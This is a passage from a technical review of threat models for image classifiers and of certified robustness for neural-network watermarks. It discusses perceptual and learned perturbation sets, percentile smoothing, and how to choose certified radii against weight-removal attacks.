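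Two of the attacks search the LPIPS ball itself. Perceptual PGD adapts projected gradient descent to the new distance. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) adds a penalty for leaving the ball to the quantity that it maximises, and it usually does more damage. Participants called these shares of the pairs "different":

| Bound ε | Perceptual PGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
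| 1 | 25% | 45% |

Both attacks searched the same ball, but at a bound of 0.5 participants noticed the LPA changes three times as often as the other attack's. The ball therefore contains changes that people can see even though the distance rates them as small. This means the ball is not a sufficient set at that bound if "similar" means indistinguishable. It may still be sufficient if "similar" means "same label", but this was not tested, because participants were not asked what the pictures showed.

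The other inclusion, that the ball contains every picture people would count as similar to the original, also looks doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the team used a bound of 0.5 for its own attacks, but pictures from four more conventional attacks, which used ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and colour changes, had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13. At least some of them must lie outside the ball, so it is not a necessary set if people would count those pictures as similar.

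An imperfect set can still be useful for training. The researchers trained classifiers against a fast version of LPA and tested them on a 100-class part of ImageNet with five other attacks they had not used in training. The best classifier withstood all five on 32.5% of test images, compared with 12.3% for one trained on ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. These figures are accuracies under specific attacks, so they don't prove robustness.

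### Can a certificate rest on a learned judge?

Mangal and colleagues argue against using a second network to decide which pictures are similar, because its opaque and possibly unreliable workings would then determine the threat model. In the worst case, an attacker can fool the classifier and the similarity network together, so the paper calls any certificate that relies on the second network "always unsound".

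Let D be the set of pictures that the judge places within its threshold of x, and suppose a certifier proves that the classifier gives every picture in D the same label as x. An attacker then looks for a picture x′ that people regard as similar to x and the classifier mislabels, but that the judge scores as too distant. Such a picture lies outside D, so the attack works even though the proof is correct.

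Coverage has failed, but the certifier remains sound. Mangal and colleagues call the error a false negative. But they define a sound certifier as one without false positives, and passing a model as robust when a real attack defeats it would be a false positive. The judge can also make the opposite mistake and score a dissimilar picture as close. That makes D too large and the certificate harder to obtain, but it does not hide an attack.

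A harmful x′ exists only if D excludes a similar picture that the classifier gets wrong, so "always" is too strong. If D erred only by accepting pictures that are not similar, it would exclude no similar ones. An ℓ∞ ball also excludes similar pictures. The rotated horse lies far outside any ball in common use, and an attacker can easily rotate a picture. The advantage of the ball is that anyone can work out in advance whether it covers a given kind of change. The gaps in a learned set are hard to know, and an attacker with access to D can search for them in the same way as for errors in the classifier.

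The worry is most serious when distance is measured with the classifier's own activations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with one of their trained classifiers. LPA cut its accuracy to 2.4% when AlexNet measured the distance, but no version of the attack got accuracy below 39.6% when the classifier's own activations were used. The comparison is rough, because they used a bound of 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the classifier to allow for AlexNet's larger distances. A plausible explanation is that a change that causes a misclassification also moves the classifier's activations, so the altered picture counts as distant and drops out of the set. A certificate for that set could then improve without the classifier becoming any safer.

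One response is to certify the perceptual metric as well. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes LipSim, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, as a first perceptual metric with certified robustness to ℓ2 changes. Its developers trained it to imitate DreamSim, a learned metric tuned on human judgements of similarity. The certificate limits how much a small ℓ2 change to a picture can alter LipSim's output, so an attacker cannot push a picture out of D with a tiny pixel change. But the certificate holds only within an ℓ2 ball, and it does not prove that LipSim matches human judgement of a rotated picture or one in different light.

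The certified metric also predicts human judgements much less accurately than DreamSim, and the 2025 paper questions its practical value for that reason. That paper instead starts from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and makes it robust by training it on attacked pictures. After further training on human comparisons, the resulting metric performs about as well as DreamSim and also resists attacks. Its robustness has been shown in experiments but not certified.

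### Sets learned from examples

Instead of scoring pairs of pictures, a network can learn to generate the altered pictures. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs in which one picture is an altered version of the other, such as the same scene in clear weather and in fog. From these they train a generator g, which takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and returns an altered picture. The learned set is

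S(x) = all g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The ball now limits z instead of the pixels. Suppose z is a single number and g adds 20z to every pixel. With ε = 1.5, the set around the three-pixel picture 100, 150, 200 contains every uniform shift of up to 30 steps. It includes the brighter picture 120, 170, 220 but not 120, 130, 220. An ℓ∞ ball on the pixels that is large enough to include the brighter picture would include both.

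In practice g is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, the encoder takes both pictures of a pair and summarises the alteration as z, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the altered picture from the original and z. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve, which makes a ball a sensible region to choose.

Wong and Kolter use "necessary" and "sufficient" for two desirable properties of such sets, but they mean something different by these words than Bansal and colleagues do. A learned set has the "necessary subset" property for a pair (x, x̃) if it contains a picture within a small distance of x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" property applies to a version of the set that assigns probabilities, and holds if x̃ has at least a stated likelihood. Random samples from the set are then useful as extra training pictures.

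The necessary subset property partly resembles a necessary threat model because it requires the set to contain the altered pictures, but only approximately and only for alterations that someone has collected. Neither this property nor sufficient likelihood depends on whether everything in the set is similar to x. The set of all possible pictures, for example, satisfies the necessary subset property perfectly.

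The researchers built one set from 12 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10 pictures, including fog, blur and pixelation, and another from a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The average distance between a real altered picture and the closest match found in the learned set was 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for the lighting. Because these distances are small but not zero, a real foggy picture may be close to the set without belonging to it. A certificate for the set does not strictly cover such a picture.

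To choose ε for the corruptions, Wong and Kolter looked at the values of z that represented their examples. They picked the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their size, which gave radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2. These thresholds reflect how common an alteration is in the collection, and nobody checked them against human judgements of similarity. Accuracy under attack at the three radii was:

| Training | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
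|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted pictures | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On ℓ2 attacks | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| On attacks within the learned set | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The classifiers in the last row have an advantage because they trained on the same set that supplied the test attacks. The gap still shows that ℓ2 training helps little at the largest radius. For lighting, where the model had to mark out the materials in a scene, the comparable gain over training on the photographs themselves was from 27.1% to 35.4%.

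Learned sets also allow certificates. Since z lies in an ordinary ℓ2 ball, Wong and Kolter can apply randomized smoothing to z and prove that a prediction holds for every z within a radius. The proof covers only the pictures that g produces, so it misses any real alteration that g leaves out and includes any picture from g that no longer shows the same thing. People exercise judgement earlier than they do with a learned metric, when they decide which pairs to collect and accept each as two versions of one picture.

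### Directions that change the label

The sets so far ask how much a picture has changed. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, ask instead whether the change leads toward a picture with a different label. Their threat function, Projected Displacement, begins with "unsafe directions", the straight lines from x along which the true label eventually changes. For each such direction u, let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the point where that happens. The threat of a change δ is

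threat(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe u, of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u).

The product δ·u is how far δ moves the image in direction u. Dividing it by the distance to a new label in that direction gives the fraction of the way that δ covers. The threat is the largest such fraction over all directions.

In this exact form, every change with a threat below 1 keeps the true label. If x′ has a different label from x, the line from x to x′ is an unsafe direction, and the label changes at x′ or before it. The change therefore covers at least the distance to the point where the label changes, so its threat is at least 1. If "similar" means "same label", the set of changes with a threat below 1 is sufficient.

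This threat model need not be necessary, because it can exclude safe changes. Put x at the origin of a plane, and let the true label change wherever the first coordinate reaches 1. The change (0, 3) runs parallel to this boundary, so it is safe. But the diagonal direction, up and to the right, is unsafe and meets the boundary at distance √2. The change (0, 3) moves the point 3/√2 in that direction, so its threat is 3/√2 divided by √2, or 1.5. A threshold of 1 therefore excludes this safe change.

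The exact version also requires the true label of every possible picture, which would again take the missing oracle. For practical use, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the threat from training data. They select 50 representative pictures from each class, treat the line from x to each representative of another class as an unsafe direction, and assume that the label changes halfway along it. The halfway point is a rule of thumb, and the exact version's guarantee does not apply to this estimate.

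The estimate does separate some changes that ℓ∞ distance cannot. The researchers changed a photograph of a rose hip, a kind of fruit, in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Altered colour saturation had a threat of 0.38, random noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, and people would still call all three pictures a rose hip. The fourth change, which turned the photograph into a picture of another class, had a threat of 3.16. The set at a threshold of 1 does not contain every change that preserves the label, because it excludes the blurred rose hip.

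That threshold is about half the average threat of a change from one class to another, and the researchers call it coarse. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured 30 styles of corruption at five levels of severity. Many corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ norm as a change of class, so no ℓ∞ threshold could allow them while excluding changes of class. Projected Displacement and DreamSim could both separate most of the corruptions from the changes of class. Again, these are averages, and the dissimilar pictures were easy cases because they were whole photographs of something else. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could craft a small change that alters what a picture shows without moving it far toward any of the stored examples.

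Projected Displacement has practical advantages over a neural metric. Its set is convex (the straight line between any two members stays inside), so an efficient calculation can return an attack that has left the set. It also needs no data on human similarity judgements, and users can adapt it to what they mean by "similar". In one example, a change to the background alone had a threat of 1.4, but a threat of 0 under a variant that ignores the background.

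### Combining measures

Each measure has its own gaps, and combining several does not necessarily close them. Sharif and colleagues' rule about combining flawed sets applies here too. Joining unnecessary conditions with "and" does not produce a necessary one, and joining insufficient conditions with "or" does not produce a sufficient one.

For example, let condition A be an ℓ∞ distance of at most 8/255 and condition B an SSIM of at least 0.9. The rotated horse is similar to its original but fails both conditions, so it fails "A and B". The portrait with the swapped face shows someone else, but its SSIM is 0.95, so it meets B and therefore "A or B".

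The opposite pairings can help. An "or" can add missing pictures, as when "or x′ is a slight rotation and shift of x" admits the horse. An "and" can remove dissimilar ones, as when A excludes a swapped face that B admits. But because "and" can only shrink a set and "or" can only enlarge it, a measure with both faults, such as SSIM, needs both operations, and fixing one fault may make the other worse.

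Muthukumar and colleagues tested six classifiers from a public robustness ranking on altered pictures that had to meet two conditions: an ℓ∞ distance of at most 16/255 from the original and a Projected Displacement threat of at most 16/255. Compared with using the ℓ∞ condition alone, robust accuracy rose for every classifier, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the worst. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the extra condition removed unsafe changes. Some rise was likely anyway, because a smaller set leaves an attacker fewer options. The attack was also weak for the combined set, since it searched the ℓ∞ ball and only then moved its result into the smaller set. By Sharif and colleagues' rule, the combined set still excludes every blurred or recoloured picture that the ℓ∞ ball excluded, including those that Projected Displacement alone would have admitted.

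## Certifying a watermark against changes to the weights

Bansal and colleagues could not calculate exactly how far a thief must move the weights of ResNet-18 to remove a watermark. They cite Goldberger and colleagues, who had computed the smallest such change, but only for a network with 150 hidden neurons. Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it only requires running them.

### Training under noise

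A certifier can guarantee little about an ordinary watermark. In *IPCert*, Jiang, Fang and Gong (2023) trained ResNet-18 models on 100 trigger images in the usual way. They then ran PGD on the weights to find changes that broke the watermark but kept the test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 2 reduced trigger-set accuracy to almost zero.

Bansal and colleagues train the watermark to survive noise. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the network first learns from ordinary pictures and then from the trigger set under noise. For the second step, the program draws G, a list of random numbers with one for each weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It adds G to the weights θ and calculates how to change θ so that the noisy copy gives the preset answers to the trigger images. It does this for 20 noise levels, rising from 0.05 to 1, with 100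 draws at each level. It then averages the 2,000 results and uses the average to update θ once. The levels rise gradually because adding the full noise at once made training unstable. The first five epochs skip the watermark training, which recovers some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

The procedure never runs the noisy copies on the ordinary pictures, so it trains them only to memorize the trigger set, not to be useful classifiers.

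### The smoothed accuracy and its bound

Let f(θ) be the trigger-set accuracy of a model with weights θ. The smoothed accuracy is the median of f(θ + G) over random noise G. To estimate it, a verifier makes many noisy copies of the model, tests each one on the trigger set, and takes the median score.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this technique, percentile smoothing, for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around the things in a picture. A few extreme outputs can shift an average a lot, but they hardly affect a median. Trigger-set accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a bound on the average is also possible, but it can be much weaker. If every noisy copy scores exactly 90%, then for a weight change as long as σ, the bound on the average guarantees only 61%, while the percentile bound guarantees 90%.

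Write h_p(θ) for the p-th percentile of the noisy scores, the score that a share p of the copies fall below. (The formal definition takes more care over ties.) The certificate is

h_50%(θ + δ) ≥ h_Φ(−ε/σ)(θ) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < ε,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On the left is the median that a verifier would find on the thief's altered copy. On the right is a lower percentile, which the owner can estimate from the original model before any theft.

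To see why this works, pick a score y and call a noisy copy bad if it scores below y. Suppose that a share p of the copies around θ are bad. When the thief moves the weights by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with them. The most damaging possibility is that the bad copies all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the thief pushes the cloud straight toward them. Along that one direction the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the share of bad copies can rise to at most

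Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

The median stays at or above y as long as this share is at most one half, which means p is at most Φ(−ε/σ).

For example, let σ = 1 and suppose that a model keeps its watermark perfectly until the weights move a distance of 1 in one direction, and loses it completely beyond that. About 16% of the noisy copies lose the watermark. If the thief moves the weights almost 1 in that direction, the share rises to almost 50%, and the median is still 100%. A slightly longer move brings the median down to zero. The certified radius equals the distance at which the median drops, so nobody who knows only the percentiles could prove a larger one.

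The noise is far larger than the radius. With σ = 1 and the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, G has a length of about 3,300. But it typically moves the weights by only about 1 in any one direction, and the proof depends on the size of the noise in the direction the thief moves the weights.

With σ = 1, radii of 0.6, 1 and 1.2 correspond to the 27th, 16th and 12th percentiles of the noisy scores. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also applies this bound to watermarks hidden in images, adding the noise to the pixels.

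### How far 10,000 samples can reach

Bansal and colleagues estimate the percentiles from 10,000 noisy copies. An estimate can be too high by chance, so the owner has to base the guarantee on a slightly lower score. Chiang and colleagues use the binomial distribution to work out how much lower. For ε = σ, the 16th percentile of 10,000 sorted scores is at about position 1,587, counting from the worst. At 99.9% confidence, the owner would use roughly position 1,470 instead.

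The lowest score gives the largest radius that the sample allows. It is a valid lower bound on the p-th percentile unless all 10,000 copies score above that percentile, which has probability (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this probability to 0.001 gives p ≈ 0.069%, which corresponds to about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution. So 10,000 samples allow a radius of up to about 3.2σ, and a million would raise this only to about 4.3σ.

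With σ = 1, sampling would therefore permit certificates up to a radius of 3.2, but Bansal and colleagues certify almost nothing at 1.2. The watermark's tolerance to noise limits their certificates, so more sampling would barely help.

### Certified results for CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The team certified three kinds of trigger set on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each entry below is the lowest trigger-set accuracy the smoothed model can have after any weight change within the radius, with σ = 1.

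| Data | Trigger images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Text overlay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 0% |
| MNIST | Text overlay | 100% | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Noise pattern | 100% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
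| MNIST | Unrelated pictures | 100% | 94% | 45% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Each radius corresponds to a percentile of the noisy copies' scores, so the rows also show how those scores are distributed. For the text overlay on CIFAR-10, the score is 93% near the 21st percentile, 51% near the 16th and 5% near the 12th. Most copies therefore keep the watermark almost intact, but roughly one in eight has lost it. The certified score falls close to zero once the radius is large enough that its percentile lies within that group.

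A certificate is useful only if the trigger-set accuracy it guarantees is higher than independently trained models reach. Jiang, Fang and Gong trained 50 such models on CIFAR-10 and checked them with median smoothing, and the highest score was 16%. Bansal and colleagues treat a watermark as lost below 30% in their removal tests. By that standard, the CIFAR-10 certificates are useful up to a radius of 1 for all three trigger sets. The MNIST certificates are useful up to 0.6 for the text overlay and the unrelated pictures, and up to 0.4 for the noise pattern. A guarantee of 5% at radius 1.2 is valid but can't show theft, because guessing at random among ten classes would score about 10%.

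To judge whether a radius of 1 is large, which the table alone does not show, Bansal and colleagues attack the model's ordinary accuracy within balls of different sizes.

### The price of more noise

An owner who wants a larger radius can train with more noise, at some cost in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training without noise gave 89.3% test accuracy, and σ = 1 reduced it to 86.0%. The loss was smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes (1.1 points), and on MNIST (0.1 points). With the text overlay on CIFAR-10, raising σ further gave these results:

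| σ | Test accuracy | Certified at 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | At 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.00% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 84.56% | 97% | 63% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 84.18% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

Raising σ from 1 to 1.2 lowers test accuracy by 1.82 points and nearly doubles the watermark accuracy certified at radius 1. Part of the gain comes from the bound itself, which depends only on ε/σ. If the noisy copies scored as before, every certified radius would grow by 20%, and the 51% certified at radius 1 with σ = 1 would be certified at radius 1.2. The model trained with σ = 1.2 has 74% certified at that radius, so its noisy copies also kept the watermark better, despite the stronger noise.

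The trade-off is uneven, though. The increase to 1.1 lowers test accuracy by 1.44 points and adds 12 points at radius 1, while the increase from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers test accuracy by only 0.38 points and adds 35. Each setting has only a single figure, so some of this difference may be chance variation between training runs, and I would not use it to estimate how much test accuracy is lost for each point gained at radius 1.

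Too much noise can also prevent training. With σ = 1.5 and otherwise unchanged settings, the team could not train a model. They found other settings that worked and gave more robustness, but left those results out of the comparison. Even when training succeeds, more noise is not always better. Jiang, Fang and Gong got their best watermark certificates with σ = 0.5.

Their method, IPCert, differs in how it combines the noisy copies. Percentile smoothing scores each copy on the whole trigger set and takes the median score. IPCert lets the copies vote on each trigger image separately. Suppose there are three trigger images and three copies, and each copy gets a different image wrong. Every copy scores 67%, so the median is 67%, but the vote is right on all three images. Each image then has its own certified radius,

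r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower limit on the share of copies that give the winning label and p_B is an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. With σ = 1 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 1.28. On CIFAR-10, voting certified every trigger label up to a radius of 1.25, whereas median smoothing weakened noticeably beyond 0.75. Both used 10,000 noisy copies, so the gain came from combining the same kind of evidence differently.

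### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed accuracy, and computing that requires adding noise to the suspect model's weights. A verifier who can only send images to the model through an online interface measures f(θ + δ), the accuracy of the model without added noise, for which the certificate sets no minimum. A thief might find a small change to the weights that removes the watermark from this model while most of its noisy copies still carry it.

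Bansal and colleagues found that noise training often helps the plain model keep its watermark too, but that is experimental evidence.

### Other norms

A thief might change every weight by a tiny amount, which an ℓ∞ ball describes more naturally than an ℓ2 ball. Converting the ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ gives only a small radius. If each of 11 million weights moves by r, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 3,300r, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.0003. For a fixed ℓ2 radius, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as the network gets larger.

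In *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that Gaussian smoothing gives no meaningful certificate for large networks under ℓp norms with p above 2. They replace the Gaussian average with one based on mollifiers, smooth functions that average out the roughness of another function. The resulting radius does not depend on the number of weights and holds for every ℓp norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. They also use the theory of partial differential equations to approximate the average, which reduces the computation needed for sampling.

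The argument for the new radius is that it doesn't depend on network size and covers a range of norms. These are advantages for the proof, but an owner can't use them to determine how far the weights can move before the model is no longer worth stealing.

### Text-to-image models

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) extend weight smoothing to text-to-image models in *Cert-LAS*. They watermark Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model, without a special trigger. The owner keeps a second copy of Stable Diffusion private and uses it as a classifier. The classifier adds noise to a picture, predicts that noise under the prompt "a photo of a cat" and again under "a photo of a dog", and picks the prompt with the smaller error. The owner trains the public model so that its cat pictures still look like cats to people but lean slightly toward "dog" for the private classifier.

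To check a suspect model, the verifier adds noise to its weights, generates pictures and counts how often the classifier gives the watermark's answer. The verifier does the same with an unwatermarked reference model. In the main setting, the reference gave that answer 12.5% of the time, and a statistical test would attribute a suspect to the owner only if its rate exceeded 42.6%. The watermarked model scored about 100%. Innocent models stayed below the threshold, and the highest rate among them was 31.2%.

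To set the noise for each layer, Qi and colleagues fine-tune the model briefly and record how far each layer moves compared with the average. They then give each layer noise in proportion to its movement, while keeping the average squared noise per weight at 0.01². For two layers of equal size, one moving 1.5 times the average and the other 0.5 times, the noise levels are about 0.0134 and 0.0045.

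The certified set is then an ellipsoid, which is longer in the layers that received more noise. Its radius R limits

√(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖²/σ₂² + …) ≤ R,

where δ₁ is the change to the first layer and σ₁ is that layer's noise level. The radius therefore counts multiples of the noise. With R = 1.48, the thief in the two-layer example could move the first layer by 0.020 or the second by 0.0066, and a layer with average noise by about 0.015. A radius of 1.48 here and a radius of 1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier are in different units, and nobody should compare them directly.

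The team multiplied all the noise levels by a common factor and compared the results with uniform noise:

| Noise factor | Radius, uniform noise | Radius, layer-dependent | Ownership confirmed, uniform | Ownership confirmed, layer-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.48 | 81.2% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 64.7% | 93.8% |
| 1.4 | 0.00 | 1.428 | 38.5% | 84.7% |

Layer-dependent noise clearly suits this watermark better. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the two columns of radii describe sets of different shapes and come from different formulas. In the two-layer example, a uniform radius of 0.81 would allow a change of 0.0081 to the second layer, more than the 0.0066 that the ellipsoid allows. The layer-dependent radius peaks at a factor of 1.2 and then falls, because beyond that point the noise destroys the watermark faster than it extends the bound.

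The proof resembles that of the percentile bound, but it bounds an average. With a noise factor of 1, if a share P of the noisy copies reach a given score, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − R) of them still do after a change of size R. For example, if 99% of the copies give the watermark's answer at least 90% of the time, at least 80% of them still do after a change of size 1.48. The average is then at least 0.9 × 0.80, or 72%, well above the threshold of 42.6%. Qi and colleagues get a tighter bound by adding up such terms for 100 different scores.

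This guarantee holds only if the change to the weights lies inside the ellipsoid and the verifier has the weights, the owner's original private classifier and a suitable reference model. No certificate applies if the verifier can only query the model. When the team substituted other classifiers at the checking stage, verification failed every time. The statistical test runs at the 5% level, much looser than the usual 0.1% (99.9% confidence).

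The team attacked the weights using PGD with ℓ2 budgets from 0.2 to 0.8 and measured how often they could still detect the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. They never detected it without smoothing, but with smoothing they detected it 100% of the time at a budget of 0.2 and 96.5% of the time at 0.8. These budgets are more than ten times what the certificate allows in a layer with average noise, so the detection rates are experimental results that the certificate doesn't guarantee, and a stronger attack might lower them.

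Qi and colleagues come closer than Ren and colleagues to asking which altered models are still useful. Their ellipsoid is longest in the layers that fine-tuning changes most, and fine-tuning is how people normally adapt a model they intend to use. But fine-tuning determines only the ellipsoid's shape. Its size is set by the largest R for which the proof succeeds, regardless of the quality of the pictures that models at that distance produce.

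They do measure picture quality when they compress the watermarked model. Moderate compression left verification at 100%. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision reduced it markedly, but also degraded the pictures so much that the team considered the model unusable. The experiment doesn't show how far the weights can change in other ways before the model becomes unusable, so it cannot justify a radius of 1.48 or any other.

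## Choosing the radius by measuring accuracy under attack

A certified radius of 1 in weight space means little unless we know what the models at that distance are like. Bansal and colleagues tried to find out by running PGD on their own classifier's weights to degrade its ordinary accuracy, without targeting the watermark. If even the worst model in a ball still classifies well, every model in the ball counts as similar to the original, and the ball is sufficient.

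### From an attack to a radius

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the test accuracy t at which an altered model still counts as similar.
2. For each radius, search the ball for the model with the lowest test accuracy.
3. Take the largest radius at which that lowest accuracy is still at least t.
4. Compare this radius with the one to which the watermark's certificate extends.

In symbols, let A(ε) be the lowest test accuracy of any model within distance ε of the original. The radius of the largest sufficient ball is then

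r_in(t) = the largest ε with A(ε) ≥ t.

Nobody can calculate A(ε) for a network with 11 million weights, so the lowest accuracy found under the attack, Â(ε), serves as an estimate.

Bansal and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.001 and gradients calculated over 2,560 images. If a step takes the change outside the ball, the projection scales the whole change down to fit. At radius 0.6, for example, it would multiply a change of length 0.75 by 0.8.

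The table sets the results beside the certified trigger-set accuracy for σ = 1, as a range over the three kinds of trigger set.

| Radius | Lowest test accuracy found | Certified trigger-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.8% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80.5% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 76.2% | 93–100% |
| 1.0 | 67.1% | 35–51% |
| 1.2 | 56.1% | 0–5% |
| 1.4 | 32.0% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 18.4% | 0% |
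| 1.8 | 8.4% | 0% |

The attacked model was presumably the watermarked one, which has an accuracy of 86.0% before any change. If so, a change of length 0.2 barely lowers its accuracy. Accuracy falls slowly up to a length of about 0.8 and fastest between 1.2 and 1.4, where it drops by 24 points.

### How much accuracy may a stolen copy lose?

Bansal and colleagues suggest counting every model with more than 80% test accuracy as similar. The largest radius in the table that meets this standard is 0.6, where the attack reduced accuracy to 80.5%. At that radius, the certificate guarantees 100% trigger-set accuracy for all three trigger sets. Bansal and colleagues conclude that their certified radii, which run from 0.2 to 1.2, are about the right size, but acknowledge that the threshold is partly a matter of judgement.

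The paper's appendix uses a stricter threshold when testing removal attacks, and counts a watermark as removed only if the thief's model keeps more than 82% test accuracy. This follows Lukas and colleagues, who treat a removal attack as a failure if the model loses more than 5% of its accuracy. Taking 5% off 86.0% leaves 81.7%, or roughly 82%. By this rule a radius of 0.6 is too large, because the attack found a model at that radius with 80.5% accuracy, so the chosen radius drops to 0.4. The certified trigger-set accuracy at 0.4 is also 100%.

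One could also measure the drop in accuracy from the 89.3% that the same network reaches without noise training, since a thief could get that accuracy from an ordinary model. A 5% relative drop gives a threshold of 84.8% and a radius of 0.2. Three defensible readings of "similar accuracy" therefore give radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

The radius is this sensitive to the threshold because the curve is nearly flat where the plausible thresholds lie. Linear interpolation between the table's entries gives an accuracy of 82% at a radius of about 0.45 and 80% at about 0.62, so tolerating one more point of lost accuracy in that range adds almost 0.1 to the radius. Between radii of 1.2 and 1.4 it would add less than 0.01, but a threshold there, such as 40%, would be implausibly low for a classifier that started at 86%.

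The disagreement matters little for this watermark, since its certificate is complete at all three radii, but it would matter for a weaker certificate. On MNIST, the certificates guarantee between 91% and 95% at a radius of 0.4 but only between 7% and 47% at 0.6, so the choice of radius would decide whether they look adequate. However, Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only for CIFAR-10, and a network for handwritten digits may tolerate larger or smaller changes. They still use the CIFAR-10 range when they describe a certificate at 0.4 as substantial on all their datasets.

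With a fixed threshold, the chosen radius also depends on the noise used in training. The model trained with σ = 1.2 has much better certificates, but its accuracy before any attack is lower, at 84.18%. Suppose an attack lowers this model's accuracy by as many points at each radius as it lowered the other's. Its accuracy would then be about 84.0% at radius 0.2, 80.7% at 0.4 and 78.7% at 0.6. The 80% threshold would give a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the 82% threshold 0.2 instead of 0.4. The model would therefore have larger certificates but a smaller ball for them to fill. A threshold relative to each model's starting accuracy avoids this, but it hides the accuracy already lost to the noise.

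### What happens at a radius of 1.8

At a radius of 1.8, the attack found a model with 8.4% accuracy, which is below chance and no better than an untrained network. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an appropriate radius lies between 0 and 1.8, and that defending against a larger one is "meaningless".

This is partly right, because any threshold an owner picks should at least exclude models that do no better than chance, and the ball of radius 1.8 contains one. Neither that ball nor any larger one is therefore sufficient under a sensible threshold, so 1.8 is an upper limit on r_in for the most lenient owner.

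A certificate beyond 1.8 could still be useful. The table reports only the worst model found in each ball. A ball of radius 2 may contain a few ruined models and many good ones, and a certificate for that radius would protect the watermark in all the good ones too.

The toy network from earlier, with two weights and output a·b·x, shows the gap. It starts at (1, 1) and works well as long as a·b is between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights (2, 0.5) compute the same function and are at distance √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. A thief could use them just as well, and a certificate of radius 1 would not cover them. Yet by the reasoning behind the 1.8 limit, certifying beyond 1 would be meaningless, because the nearest model that outputs zero for every input, (0, 1), is at distance 1. Similar changes are possible in ResNet-18, since doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it can leave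 the output unchanged.

Working models do exist at these distances. Jiang, Fang and Gong found one when they removed a CIFAR-10 watermark with a change of length 2 that kept the test accuracy, as described earlier. They looked for the change δ that minimised

−λ · (average loss on the trigger images) + (average loss on ordinary pictures), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.

The first term rewards forgetting the trigger labels, and the second penalizes any loss of ordinary accuracy. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps, used 1,000 test pictures for the second term and measured accuracy on the remaining test pictures. The attack therefore finds an accurate model without the watermark at about the same distance at which another attack finds a ruined one. Their target was a different ResNet-18 with an ordinary watermark, and they checked the watermark without smoothing, so the result doesn't contradict any certificate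 by Bansal and colleagues. But this result and a fine-tuned copy of theirs, which scored 92% at a distance of about 16, both undermine the idea that nothing beyond 1.8 is worth defending.

In language models, the worst direction can have a very different effect from a typical one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models by equal distances in random directions and in the most damaging direction they could find. Along random directions, performance stayed nearly the same up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction, it had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, they showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left its score on a safety test unchanged at a noise level of 0.01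 per weight, which moves the weights a total distance of more than 800. The direction of a benign fine-tuning run in the same model behaved much like a random one.

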